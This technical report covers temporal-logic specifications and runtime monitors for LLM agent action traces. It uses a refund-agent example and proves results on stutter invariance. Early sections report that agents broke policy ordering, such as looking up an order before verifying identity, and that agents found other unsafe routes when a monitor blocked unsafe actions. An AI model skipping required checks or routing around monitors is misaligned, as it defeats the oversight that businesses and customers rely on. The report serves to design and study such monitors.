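# Stutter-Invariant Temporal Specifications for Monitoring AI Agent Action Traces

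## Agent traces, temporal logic and runtime monitors

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, mostly calls to software tools such as a database or a payment service, and reads each result before choosing the next. A runtime monitor is a separate, much simpler program that reads the agent's actions as they happen and raises an alarm, or blocks a call, when they break a rule. Many of the rules that businesses want specify which action must come first. For example, the agent must identify the customer before opening the order, or get approval before moving money. Such a rule is a temporal specification, and it is usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs.

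Agents retry calls, send duplicates and pause to reason, so a monitor's input contains many steps that repeat the previous step or do nothing. A specification is stutter-invariant if adding or removing such steps never changes whether a trace satisfies it. Some safety rules should have this property, but others, such as a limit on payments, should not.

Agents break ordering rules even when the rules are in their instructions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, ran agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark. In one case, a customer asked to return a camera, and the shop's policy required the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. The agent instead looked up the order immediately and read out its details, even though a second LLM was supposed to check its output. Without any guardrail, Claude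 Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading models at the time, scored 77.4% and 83.7% on conformance to policy.

The agent's final message often doesn't show the violation. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a refund desk and planted faults in correct runs, including 50 refunds that skipped the eligibility check. The reply to the customer was the same with or without the check, so an LLM judge that read only the request and the reply flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the clean ones. A simple rule checker that examined the steps caught all 50.

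*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. In one of those studies, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The effectiveness of a monitor therefore depends heavily on the rules it enforces.

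### From a tool call to a letter

A trace is the finite or infinite sequence of steps that a monitor reads. The contents of a step vary a little between systems. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records the tool's name, arguments, result and position in the sequence. Mohammadi also includes the thought that the model wrote before the call. Kamath and colleagues add the state of the tools, because some rules depend on facts that don't appear in any call, such as which card was used to pay for the order. A message to the customer can also be a step.

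To use LTL on these raw records, the monitor's designer first has to convert each step into a letter. The designer picks a finite set of atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "this step is a refund call". A labelling function then maps each step to its letter, which is the set of propositions true at that step.

For tool calls, labelling can be a plain match on the tool's name. A proposition like "the agent greeted the customer warmly" needs a classifier or another LLM, which will sometimes label events wrongly. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, prove their monitor sound only on the assumption of perfect labels. They still recommend using an LLM to label single events and a formula to check their order. When they asked LLMs to judge whole rules over a log, accuracy fell as the relevant events moved further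 apart and as the number of rules grew.

A refund agent at an online shop serves as an example. Five propositions matter for now: `verify` (a successful identity check), `lookup`, `approve`, `refund` and `failed`. One run goes like this.

| Step | What the log records | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent verifies the customer's identity | {verify} |
| 2 | It looks up the order; the call times out | {lookup, failed} |
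| 3 | It looks up the order again and gets it | {lookup} |
| 4 | It thinks, and calls nothing | { } |
| 5 | It obtains an approval for the refund | {approve} |
| 6 | It calls the refund tool | {refund} |
| 7 | It calls the refund tool | {refund} |

The monitor reads only the letters, so it has no access to anything they leave out. Steps 6 and 7 have the same letter, so the monitor cannot distinguish them, and the letters don't show whether the shop paid twice or the logging software recorded one call twice. Steps 2 and 3 differ only because the designer included `failed`. *PrefixGuard* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a retail agent, with one proposition for any call to the exchange tool and another for a call that the shop accepted.

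So the choice of letters is part of the rule. Barke and Murali (2026) point out in *Agents as Software* that the same run can yield several event logs, and monitors reading those logs may reach different verdicts on whether the agent broke the specification. The letters above record which call the agent made (an event encoding), but a designer could instead have them record what is true of the account after the call (a state encoding).

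### The operators of LTL

An LTL formula is true or false at each position of a trace a₁a₂a₃…, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at position 1. A proposition p is true at position i if p belongs to the letter aᵢ. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies) have their ordinary meaning. Two operators do the work for the future:

- X φ ("next") is true at i if φ is true at i+1.
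- φ U ψ ("until") is true at i if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.

The other operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always") stands for ¬F¬φ. φ W ψ ("weak until") stands for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, which, unlike φ U ψ, does not require ψ ever to hold.

LTL also has past-time operators. Y φ ("previous") is true at i if i > 1 and φ is true at i−1, so it is always false at the first step. φ S ψ ("since") is true at i if ψ is true at some position j ≤ i and φ is true at every position after j, up to and including i. These operators suit a monitor well because it already has the past part of the trace. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, a tool that treats an LLM conversation as a trace and checks past-time rules on it.

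| Operator | Example | In words |
|---|---|---|
| G | G ¬delete | The agent never deletes a record |
| F | F reply | The agent replies at some point |
| U | ¬ship U paid | Nothing ships until payment arrives, and payment does arrive |
| W | ¬ship W paid | Nothing ships until payment arrives, which may be never |
| X | G(failed → X reply) | Right after any failed call, the agent sends a reply |
| Y | Y failed | The step just before this one was a failed call |
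| S | ¬logout S login | The customer logged in and has not logged out since |

Two details of these definitions differ between authors. One is whether the current position can count as the "some position" in U and S. It can in this report, as in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026). *Runtime Verification*, the lecture notes by Bollig (2026), starts instead from a strict until, in which ψ must hold at a strictly later position and φ needs to hold only at the positions in between. The strict version makes X redundant, because "false until φ" allows no positions in between and so requires φ to hold at the next step. A formula can therefore express "next" without containing the letter X, and a reader checking for "next" has to know which until the author used.

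Elkoussy and Perez make X φ false at the last step of a finite trace, whatever φ is. A "weak next", which is true there, is also common.

### Safety, liveness and three verdicts

A monitor has only a prefix of the trace, and some rules are easier to check from a prefix than others. A bad prefix of a property is a finite prefix whose every continuation violates the property. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) credits the notion to Kupferman and Vardi. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. G ¬delete is a safety property because, in any trace that violates it, the prefix ending at the first deletion is bad.

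By contrast, any finite prefix can be extended to a trace that satisfies a liveness property. For example, F reply is a liveness property because, however long the agent has been silent, it might reply at the next step. Liveness properties therefore have no bad prefixes, which is why Elkoussy and Perez check them after the run ends instead of enforcing them live.

Many useful rules combine safety and liveness. For example, ¬ship U paid is equivalent to (¬ship W paid) ∧ F paid, where the first part is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give a new, computer-checked proof in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*.

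What should a monitor report, then, after a prefix u? The standard answer, due to Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, has three verdicts:

- violated, if every infinite continuation of u violates the property (u is a bad prefix);
- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies it (u is a good prefix);
- undecided, otherwise.

Because the definition quantifies over futures, a program cannot in general work out the verdict on a formula by combining the verdicts on its parts. Amjad and colleagues discuss formulas of the form F a ∨ F ¬a. If a is `refund`, the formula says that some step is a refund or some step is not. It is satisfied before the agent has done anything, because the first step will be one or the other, but each half is still undecided at that point. A monitor can also stay undecided forever on some properties. Bollig's example is GF p, "p happens again and again without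 end", which no finite prefix can confirm or refute.

The three verdicts apply while the agent is running. Once the run ends, the trace is a complete finite sequence, and each formula is either true or false on it.

### Five rules for a refund agent

The shop in the example wants its agent to obey five rules.

- **R1.** No lookup before verification.
- **R2.** A refund must come directly after an approval.
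- **R3.** Each refund needs its own approval.
- **R4.** No more than three failed calls in a row.
- **R5.** Between opening and closing a case, the agent may make only lookups.

These rules are ordinary. Barke and Murali list R1, almost word for word, among the properties typical of work on agent reliability, and classify it as an LTL property. They also list a rule similar to R3, in which the agent may use a confirmation token only once, but assign it to a different formalism. The tools themselves probably won't enforce these rules. Mohammadi's refund tool is designed to issue refunds whether or not anyone checked eligibility, because a real payment service would do the same.

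R1 in LTL is

¬lookup W verify

that is, no lookup happens until a verification does. The operator is W and not U because a customer who gives up before proving their identity has made the agent break no rule.

A monitor for R1 needs three states, one for each verdict. In Bollig's notes, a monitor is a Moore machine, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each state and letter, and an output for each state. The monitor for R1 starts in "undecided", and its full table is:

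| Current state | Letter contains verify | Letter contains lookup but not verify | Letter contains neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| undecided | satisfied | violated | undecided |
| satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

Once the monitor enters a state in either of the lower two rows, it stays there. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls such states trap states. In every monitor of this kind, any continuation of a bad prefix is also bad, and any continuation of a good prefix is also good.

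The first letter of the refund agent's trace is {verify}, so the machine moves to "satisfied" and the remaining six letters change nothing. The τ-bench agent that opened the camera order straight away would have produced {lookup} as its first letter, giving the verdict "violated" at step 1. To prevent a breach as well as report it, the monitor has to read the letter of a proposed call before the tool runs. Elkoussy and Perez do this by adding the proposed call to the prefix and letting it through only if the extended prefix violates no enforceable rule.

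Not every monitor is so small. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking (Extended Version)*, note that the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Alamdari and colleagues avoid building one. Their monitor keeps the formula itself and rewrites it after each letter into whatever the rest of the trace must still satisfy, a technique called progression. It rests on the equivalence

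φ W ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ W ψ)).

For R1, a letter containing `verify` turns the formula into "true", a letter containing only `lookup` turns it into "false", and an empty letter leaves ¬lookup W verify unchanged. The top row of the table shows the same three transitions.

The other four rules are easy to check by eye on this trace. R2 is violated at step 7 because the step before the second refund is also a refund. R3 is violated at the same step because there is only one approval for two refunds. R4 is undecided because there has been one failure so far and more could follow. R5 is also undecided because the agent has not opened a case. Which of these answers should change if a step repeats or the agent adds an idle step?

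## Stutter equivalence, and why formulas without "next" cannot see repeated steps

A stuttering step is a step with the same letter as the step before it. The refund agent's trace has only one, the second refund call at step 7. The idle step 4 does not count, because its empty letter differs from the {lookup} before it. The full trace violates R2 and R3, but it satisfies both if step 7 is removed. The result for R1 stays the same, and would do so however many extra copies of each step the log contained, because its formula, ¬lookup W verify, does not use X. The same is true of every LTL formula without X.

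### Which traces are equivalent

Two traces are stutter-equivalent if they become the same once every run of equal letters shrinks to a single copy. In the table below, a, b and c are different letters, and ^ω means that the letter or bracketed group before it repeats forever.

| One trace | Another trace | After shrinking | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| aabbbc^ω | abc^ω | both abc^ω | yes |
| (abbccca)^ω | (aaaabc)^ω | both (abc)^ω | yes |
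| (abac)^ω | (aaaabcc)^ω | (abac)^ω and (abc)^ω | no |
| ababc^ω | abc^ω | no change to either | no |
| a^ω | aaab^ω | a^ω and ab^ω | no |

The pairs that begin with (abbccca)^ω and (abac)^ω come from *Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance* (Merz, 2026), a set of definitions and proofs checked with the proof assistant Isabelle. The ababc^ω row matters for agents because it shows that only consecutive repeats of a letter collapse. If an agent issues a refund, pauses to think and issues another refund, its trace is {refund}{ }{refund}, which is not equivalent to {refund}.

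Cutting a letter that repeats forever to one copy would turn an infinite trace into a finite one. Kučera and Strejček (2005), in *The stuttering principle revisited*, therefore delete a repeated letter only if a different letter occurs somewhere later, which keeps the endless run of c in abc^ω. Michaud and Duret-Lutz, in *Practical Stutter-Invariance Checks for ω-Regular Languages*, add copies instead of deleting them. They call a property stutter-invariant if replacing each letter of a trace with one or more copies never changes whether the trace satisfies it. The number of copies may differ from letter to letter but must be finite, even if infinitely many letters are repeated.

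### The invariance proof

The theorem is that stutter-equivalent traces satisfy the same X-free formulas. To prove it, we take two equivalent traces σ and τ and cut each into blocks, where a block is a longest possible run of one letter. Because the traces are equivalent, the nth block of σ has the same letter as the nth block of τ, and only their lengths can differ. We call a position i of σ and a position j of τ partners if they lie in blocks with the same number. For example, in σ = aabc^ω and τ = abbbc^ω, the only b in σ is at position 3, and its partners are positions 2, 3 and 4 of τ.

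We prove by induction on the formula that an X-free formula has the same truth value at any two partners. This is enough for the theorem because position 1 of σ and position 1 of τ are always partners. We first prove the claim for single propositions, then for each larger formula, assuming it holds for the formula's parts. There are only three cases because F, G and W are abbreviations.

**Propositions.** Partners have the same letter, so the same propositions are true at both.

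The values of **¬φ** and **φ ∧ ψ** at a position depend only on the values of φ and ψ at that position, which by assumption agree at partners.

**φ U ψ.** Let i and j be partners, and suppose φ U ψ is true at position i of σ. Then ψ is true at some position m ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including m.

- If m lies in the same block as i, then m and j are also partners. So ψ is true at j, and φ U ψ is true at j straight away, with no positions in between to check.
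- If m lies in a later block, let n be the first position of the block with that number in τ. Since m and n are partners, ψ is true at n. Now take any position of τ from j up to but not including n. It lies either in the block that contains j or in a block between that one and the block that contains n. In both cases it has a partner in σ at which φ is true: position i itself for the block that contains j, and any position of the matching block for the others, since those blocks lie wholly between i and m. So φ is true at every position from j up to n, and φ U ψ is true at j.

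The same argument with σ and τ swapped gives the other direction, which completes the proof.

n must be the first position of its block, because if it were the second copy of its letter, φ would also have to be true at the first copy, which isn't guaranteed. Merz proves the theorem with suffixes instead of positions, and the until case of that proof uses a lemma with the same back-and-forth structure.

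The induction has no case for X because the claim is false for X. In aab^ω and ab^ω, the first positions are partners, but the second positions are not, because one has the letter a and the other has b. The strict until in Bollig's lecture notes fails for a related reason, because the later position where ψ is true could be another copy of the letter at i, while j is the last copy in its block. So an X-free formula is guaranteed to be invariant only if the definition of until includes the current position.

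We can also use the theorem to show that a rule needs X, by finding two stutter-equivalent traces where the rule is true of one and false of the other. R2 and R3 are true of the refund agent's first six steps but false of the full seven-step trace, and these two traces are stutter-equivalent. So no X-free formula over these letters expresses R2 or R3.

### Lamport's reason for dropping "next"

Leslie Lamport introduced invariance under stuttering in *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983). He wanted a way to prove that a detailed program correctly implements a coarser one, not a way to handle noisy logs.

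*Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 1993) gives the example of a program that executes x := x + 1 as one indivisible step, and a lower-level program that uses separate load, add and store instructions. If x starts at 5, its values are 5, 6 in the first program and 5, 5, 5, 6 in the second, because only the store instruction changes x. A specification that requires x to be 6 at the next step accepts the first program and rejects the second, even though the second also increments x correctly.

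In Lamport's other example, a clock that shows hours, minutes and seconds ought to satisfy the specification of a clock that shows only hours and minutes. Someone who ignores the seconds sees 11:23, 11:23, 11:23, 11:24, so the specification has to permit steps that leave the minutes unchanged. Lamport makes the same point about an hour clock in *The Specification Language TLA+* (2008). A specification that requires the hour to change at every step rules out a clock that also shows minutes, because the hour on that clock changes only at every 60th step.

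The argument also applies to steps that other components take. Lamport (2018), in *Stuttering Steps*, compares a trace to the frames of a video. A faster camera records the same state on more frames, but the system is the same, so the video should still satisfy the specification. Lamport also notes that a formula such as x + y = 1 doesn't constrain z or imply that there is no z. Similarly, a specification of one clock that required the minutes to change at every step would imply that no clock anywhere shows seconds, so the specification should allow steps in which other things change and that clock does not.

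Lamport built this into TLA, the Temporal Logic of Actions, in which a typical specification requires every step to either add one to v or leave v unchanged. In 2019, he wrote in *Advanced Topics* that he knew of no other state-based formalism that had adopted the idea. Pnueli's original temporal logic didn't need this precaution because its only basic temporal operator was "always", so all its formulas were stutter-invariant. Researchers added "next" later because they needed more expressive power to write complete specifications as lists of temporal formulas.

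Stutter invariance also helps model checkers, which are programs that test a formula against every possible run of a model. If the formula is stutter-invariant, they can often test a small selection of the runs instead. Michaud and Duret-Lutz name Spin, LTSmin and DiVinE as model checkers that use such reductions, often with a large gain in speed.

For agents, Lamport's argument is strongest when the letters describe states, because a state that lasts for two frames is still one state. Suppose a shop replaces its one-step refund tool with one that reserves the money, transfers it and confirms the transfer. If the letters record whether the customer has passed verification and whether the money has arrived, the new tool only adds repeated letters, and a rule about those two facts should not need rewriting. The argument applies much less to letters that record calls, because two refund calls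 may be two refunds.

Steps can also carry information when they measure time. *On Relaxing Metric Information in Linear Temporal Logic* (Furia and Spoletini, 2018) treats each step as one tick of a clock, so nested X operators count ticks. If one step is one day, a rule about elections every four years needs 1,460 nested X operators, and deleting an uneventful day would make the next election appear a day early. An agent's log has no such clock unless its designer adds one. It gains a step whenever the model makes a call or produces a message, so "three steps later" rarely has a stable meaning.

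### The converse, by Peled and Wilke

X-free formulas are stutter-invariant, but so are some formulas that contain X. Michaud and Duret-Lutz give the example

F(a ∧ X(¬a ∧ b)).

If a means that a case is open and b means that the customer has received a notice, then the formula is true if at some point the case closes and the customer has received the notice at the first step where it is closed. Repeating steps doesn't affect this, because however many copies there are of the last "open" letter, the final copy still comes directly before the first "closed" letter. The part under F, a ∧ X(¬a ∧ b), does depend on repetition. It is true at the start of {a}{b}… and false at the start of {a}{a}{b}…. But F only requires it to be true at some position, and in the second trace it is true one step later.

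Peled and Wilke proved in *Stutter-invariant temporal properties are expressible without the next-time operator* (1997) that every stutter-invariant property LTL can express has an X-free formula, so banning X does not make any of these properties impossible to write. Together with the invariance theorem, this means that X-free LTL expresses exactly the stutter-invariant part of LTL.

Their proof gives a recipe for removing X. Call a trace stutter-free if its letter changes at every step, except perhaps for a last letter that repeats forever. On such a trace, "at the next step" means the same as "when the letter next changes", and U can express that. For each letter v, let is(v) be the formula that is true exactly where the letter is v. With propositions a and b, for instance, is({a}) is a ∧ ¬b. The recipe works from the inside out. It leaves the other operators alone and replaces each X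 φ, once it has turned φ into an X-free φ′, with a disjunction of

- φ′ ∧ G is(v), for every letter v, and
- is(v) ∧ (is(v) U (is(w) ∧ φ′)), for every pair of different letters v and w.

The disjuncts with G cover the case where the letter never changes again. All later positions then look the same as the current one, so φ is true at the next step exactly if it is true now. The disjuncts with U are true when the letter is v now and stays v until it becomes w, and φ′ is true at that moment. On a stutter-free trace, that moment must be the next position, because the current letter is v, not w, and v can't repeat before the change.

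So φ and its translation φ′ agree on every stutter-free trace. They might still disagree on other traces, and here the proof uses the assumption that φ is stutter-invariant. Let σ be any trace and let σ° be its shrunk version, which is stutter-free. Then:

1. σ satisfies φ exactly if σ° does, because φ is stutter-invariant.
2. σ° satisfies φ exactly if it satisfies φ′, because σ° is stutter-free.
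3. σ° satisfies φ′ exactly if σ does, because φ′ is X-free and the invariance theorem applies to it.

Therefore φ and φ′ agree on σ. Without the assumption, step 1 fails. The recipe still produces an X-free formula from R2, for example, but that formula expresses a different rule. This suggests that we can decide whether a formula is stutter-invariant by translating it and testing whether the result is equivalent to the original.

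Peled and Wilke's published recipe left out the first is(v) in the disjuncts with U. Apparently nobody noticed the mistake for years, although other authors cited the paper more than a hundred times. Merz found it when encoding the proof for Isabelle, and Peled and Wilke acknowledged it. Without that conjunct, is(v) U (is(w) ∧ φ′) can be true immediately, because the current letter may already be w. The replacement for X φ is then true whenever φ is true now. Consider G(¬allowed → X ¬allowed), which says that an agent without permission never gains it. This rule is stutter-invariant, but the faulty recipe turns it into a formula that every trace satisfies, so a monitor for that formula would never raise an alarm. Adding the missing conjunct fixes the recipe, and the theorem still holds.

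### The recipe applied to an example

The formula F(a ∧ X(¬a ∧ b)) has two propositions, which give the four letters {a, b}, {a}, {b} and { }. The formula under X, ¬a ∧ b, contains no X, so φ′ is also ¬a ∧ b. The corrected recipe replaces X(¬a ∧ b) with sixteen disjuncts, four with G and twelve with U.

Most of them can never be true. Since ¬a ∧ b is true only where the letter is {b}, the disjuncts with U survive only if w is {b}, which leaves {a, b}, {a} and { } as choices for v. For the same reason, only one disjunct with G survives, the one that says the letter is {b} forever. The original formula also requires a to be true at the current position. That eliminates the remaining disjunct with G and the one where v is { }. Two are left:

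F( ((a ∧ b) ∧ ((a ∧ b) U (¬a ∧ b))) ∨ ((a ∧ ¬b) ∧ ((a ∧ ¬b) U (¬a ∧ b))) ).

They differ only in whether b is true while the agent waits for the change, and that makes no difference to whether the formula as a whole is true. So it simplifies to

F(a ∧ (a U (¬a ∧ b))).

This formula is equivalent to the original. If a is true now and stays true until a position where ¬a ∧ b is true, then a is true at the position just before that one, as the original formula requires. Conversely, if ¬a ∧ b is true directly after a position where a is true, then a U (¬a ∧ b) is true at the earlier position. In the example, the new formula requires the case to be open at some point and to stay open until a step where it is closed and the notice is present.

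### How large the X-free formula gets

With n propositions there are 2ⁿ letters, so there are 2ⁿ disjuncts with G and 2ⁿ(2ⁿ − 1) with U. The total is 4ⁿ, which is sixteen for n = 2, and each disjunct contains a copy of φ′. Michaud and Duret-Lutz therefore give the size of Peled and Wilke's resulting formula as O(4ⁿ·|φ|), where |φ| is the number of symbols in the original formula. When X operators are nested, a program can keep to that bound only by storing each repeated subformula once, because the formula written out in full grows by another factor of 4ⁿ at each level of nesting.

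Etessami's *A Note on a Question of Peled and Wilke Regarding Stutter-Invariant LTL* (2000) improves the recipe by expressing a change of letter as a change in a single proposition. The new recipe has two disjuncts for each proposition p. The first holds when p is true now and stays true until a step where p is false and φ′ is true, and every other proposition keeps its current value until that step. The second is the same with the values of p swapped. One more disjunct covers the case in which nothing ever changes. The recipe therefore uses 2n + 1 copies of φ′ instead of 4ⁿ. If the formula's X-depth (the deepest nesting of its X operators) is at most k, the resulting size is n^O(k)·|φ|, which is exponential in the depth but not in the number of propositions.

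The refund agent has five propositions, so a single X produces 1,024 copies of its argument under Peled and Wilke's recipe and 11 under Etessami's. With two nested X operators, the innermost argument appears about a million times under the first recipe and 121 times under the second.

Even the smaller output is unpleasant to read. Michaud and Duret-Lutz's software library Spot includes Etessami's recipe, and its documentation page *Stutter-invariant languages* applies the recipe to F(a ∧ X(¬a ∧ G b)), which is similar to the example above. The output has five disjuncts, as the formula 2n + 1 predicts, and three of them can never be true in that context. Someone who writes rules for an agent would do better to find the short version by hand. The theorem guarantees that an X-free version exists. Merz proves that this version uses only the propositions of the original formula, so a monitor for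 it needs no new labels.

### Properties that LTL cannot express

Peled and Wilke's theorem is about properties that LTL can express. As Etessami notes in *Stutter-Invariant Languages, ω-Automata, and Temporal Logic* (1999), these are a strict subset of the ω-regular properties, which are the properties of infinite traces that finite automata can recognise. Some of the ω-regular properties that LTL cannot express are stutter-invariant.

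The property "p switches on an even number of times" is stutter-invariant, because repeating a letter doesn't create a new switch. A small automaton can track whether the count is odd or even, but no LTL formula expresses the property. The proof combines Peled and Wilke's theorem with a result by Kučera and Strejček, who prove that an X-free formula whose until operators nest at most m deep (for m ≥ 1) has the same value whether a block of letters occurs m times in a row or m + 1 times. Suppose the block is {p}{ } and the trace then continues with empty letters forever. Then p switches on m times in one trace and m + 1 times in the other, so the property holds for only one of them, but the formula has the same value on both. Since m was arbitrary, no X-free formula expresses the property. No formula with X can express it either, because Peled and Wilke's theorem would then give an equivalent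 X-free formula.

Few safety rules for agents depend on whether a count is odd or even, so this gap seems small in practice. But it means the theorem doesn't transfer automatically to richer languages. The Property Specification Language (PSL) adds regular expressions to LTL, and Dax and colleagues proposed a version of Peled and Wilke's recipe for it. When Michaud and Duret-Lutz implemented that version, they found counterexamples to two of its lemmas. Dax and colleagues also have a more modest result that is still useful. They identify a fragment of PSL whose formulas are all stutter-invariant, like X-free LTL formulas.

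### A letter that repeats forever

Stutter equivalence allows any finite number of repetitions, but X-free LTL distinguishes finite from endless repetition. For example, F reply is true of an agent that fails a thousand times and then replies, but false of one that fails forever. This is why the answer in the last row of the first table is "no", and why Peled and Wilke's recipe needs the disjuncts that contain G.

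Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, part of a tutorial on Lamport's specification language, gives an example of how this can surprise people. A program manages a group of servers and should eventually take one offline. The check fails because the program may stutter forever, which is how TLA+ represents a crash. According to the tutorial, a stuttering step can never break an invariant (a condition that must hold in every state), but it can prevent a system from ever reaching a good state.

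The same is true of every stutter-invariant safety property. Suppose a trace satisfies such a property. Stop it after some prefix u and let the last letter of u, call it a, repeat forever. If the result violated the property, it would have a bad prefix, which we can take to be u followed by some finite number of extra copies of a. Now let the original trace resume after those copies. The resulting trace still violates the property, because every continuation of a bad prefix does. But it differs from the original only in finitely many copies of a, so it is stutter-equivalent to the original and must satisfy the property, which is a contradiction. An agent can therefore break a stutter-invariant rule by hanging only if the rule has a liveness part, such as an obligation to reply eventually.

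### Finite traces

Most logs are finite traces because agents' runs end. Kučera and Strejček state that their results carry over immediately to finite words, and the invariance proof above works unchanged for finite traces. The last block of equal letters is then finite like the others, so a log that ends with one idle step is equivalent to the same log ending with fifty.

The proof never uses the length of a block, so it also applies when one trace is finite and the other is infinite. The finite trace ab and the infinite trace ab^ω differ only in the length of their last block, so they satisfy the same X-free formulas. Lamport uses the common technique of representing a terminated program as an infinite trace in which the final state repeats. This padding doesn't change whether an X-free formula is true, but it can change whether a formula with X is true. At the last step of a finite trace,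 Elkoussy and Perez make X φ false for every φ, whereas at the same step of the padded trace, X φ is true whenever φ is.

Peled and Wilke's recipe needs a small adjustment for the same reason. In a stutter-free finite trace, G is(v) is true for some letter v only at the last step. If X φ is false at that step, the disjuncts with G must be removed. For the weak next, which is true at the last step, those disjuncts stay but without the condition φ′. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

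### Past operators

Monitors often use past-time rules, and S preserves stutter invariance just as U does. The proof mirrors the one for U. Let i and j be partners again, and suppose φ S ψ is true at i because ψ was true at some position m ≤ i and φ has been true at every position since. If m is in the same block as i, then ψ is true at j, so φ S ψ is true there too. If m is in an earlier block, let n be the last position of the matching block in τ. Then ψ is true at n. Every position after n, up to and including j, has a partner among the positions after m up to i, so φ is true at each of them and φ S ψ is true at j. Formulas that combine U and S without X or Y are therefore stutter-invariant. For example, ¬logout S login has the same truth value however often the log repeats the login step.

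Y is not safe, because two copies of the same letter can have different predecessors. The natural way to write R2 is

G(refund → Y approve).

In {approve}{refund} the step before the refund is an approval, so the rule holds. In {approve}{refund}{refund} the step before the last refund is another refund, so the rule fails, although the two traces are stutter-equivalent. As with X, some formulas that contain Y are stutter-invariant. For example, F(¬a ∧ b ∧ Y a) holds when ¬a ∧ b is true at some step directly after a step where a was true. F(a ∧ X(¬a ∧ b)) expresses the same property starting from the earlier step, and F(a ∧ (a U (¬a ∧ b))) expresses it without X or Y.

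## How to check whether a rule ignores repeated steps

The quickest check is to read the formula. If it contains neither X nor Y, and its until and since operators include the current position, the rule is stutter-invariant, so R1 passes. If the formula contains X or Y, this check is inconclusive, because some such formulas are invariant, such as G(¬allowed → X ¬allowed), and others, such as R2, are not.

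### Formulas with X that are still invariant

Harmless uses of X are common. Michaud and Duret-Lutz generated 500 random formulas that all contained X and a single proposition, and 234 of them were invariant. With two propositions, 162 of 500 were invariant, and with three, 112 were. Results are similar for formulas written by people. Spot's documentation covers 63 formulas with X from five published collections, and 24 of those are invariant.

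Some of these formulas have a recognisable shape. Păun and Chechik (1999), in *Events in Linear-Time Properties*, proved that if A and B are invariant, then so is

F(¬A ∧ XA ∧ XB).

The part ¬A ∧ XA means that A is false now and true at the next step. It is false at any step whose successor has the same letter, because A is invariant and so has the same value at both steps. The part under F can therefore be true only at the last copy in a block, and the next step starts a new block, however long the current one is. For the same reason, G((¬A ∧ XA) → XB) is invariant.

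Both invariant examples in the previous section fit these two shapes. F(a ∧ X(¬a ∧ b)) is the first shape with ¬a for A and b for B. G(¬allowed → X ¬allowed) is equivalent to the second shape with `allowed` for A and "false" for B, since it forbids `allowed` from ever changing from false to true.

Chechik and Păun (1999), in *Events in Property Patterns*, extended this to until formulas and applied it to a well-known catalogue of nine specification patterns. They added changes of value to five of the patterns and proved every resulting formula invariant. Three of the others, which describe chains of events, were already stutter-sensitive in their original form. One of them, adapted to a support agent, is

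G((open ∧ XF escalate) → XF(escalate ∧ F reply)).

Suppose a rule requires that, if the agent opens a case and escalates it at a later step, some later escalation has a reply at the same step or afterwards. If a single call both opens and escalates the case and the agent then does nothing, the trace {open, escalate}{ }{ }… satisfies the rule because there is no later escalation. If the log repeats the first step, the second copy is a later escalation without a reply, so the rule fails.

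Rules written as regular expressions have a similar problem. *Specification Languages for Stutter-Invariant Regular Properties* (Dax, Klaedtke and Leue, 2009) gives the example p⁺;q⁺, which means one or more steps with p followed by one or more steps with q. Each half is invariant, but the whole is not, because it matches the two steps {p, q}{p, q} but not the single step {p, q}. Changing the first plus to a star, which allows zero steps with p, makes the expression invariant.

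Both counterexamples need a letter containing two particular propositions. If no call can both open and escalate a case, the chain rule has the same value as its X-free version, G((open ∧ F escalate) → F(escalate ∧ F reply)), on every trace that can occur. A general-purpose checker doesn't include this restriction, so it will report the rule as sensitive. The designer can supply the restriction by adding the conjunct G ¬(open ∧ escalate). Since this conjunct is invariant, the combined formula is invariant exactly when the rule has the same value on any two equivalent traces without such letters. Siegel and Yan (2020), in *Action-Based Model Checking*, use a formula of this kind to apply ordinary LTL tools to logs with one action per step.

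Matching a formula against shapes known to be invariant is fast, and at least one tool does it automatically. But an invariant formula with a different shape will not match, so a failed match is not evidence that the formula is sensitive to repeated steps.

### Comparing a rule with its negation

A complete check has to give the right answer for every formula. Earlier versions of Spot removed the X operator with Etessami's translation and tested whether the result was equivalent to the original, but the translated formulas were often so large that the test was slow. Michaud and Duret-Lutz replaced this test with one that works on automata.

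Let L be the set of infinite traces that satisfy the rule, and let N be the set of those that violate it. Michaud and Duret-Lutz define two operations on a set of traces:

- Instut(L) contains every trace that we can get from a trace in L by replacing each letter with one or more copies of itself.
- Destut(L) contains every trace that we can get from a trace in L by removing duplicate copies, while leaving at least one copy in each block.

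In both cases we may also change nothing, so Instut(L) and Destut(L) both contain L. The theorem is that the following are equivalent:

1. The rule is stutter-invariant.
2. Instut(L) and Instut(N) have no trace in common.
3. Destut(L) and Destut(N) have no trace in common.

To see why, suppose first that the rule is invariant. Then adding or removing copies never takes a trace out of L or out of N, so Instut(L) and Destut(L) equal L, and Instut(N) and Destut(N) equal N. L and N are also disjoint.

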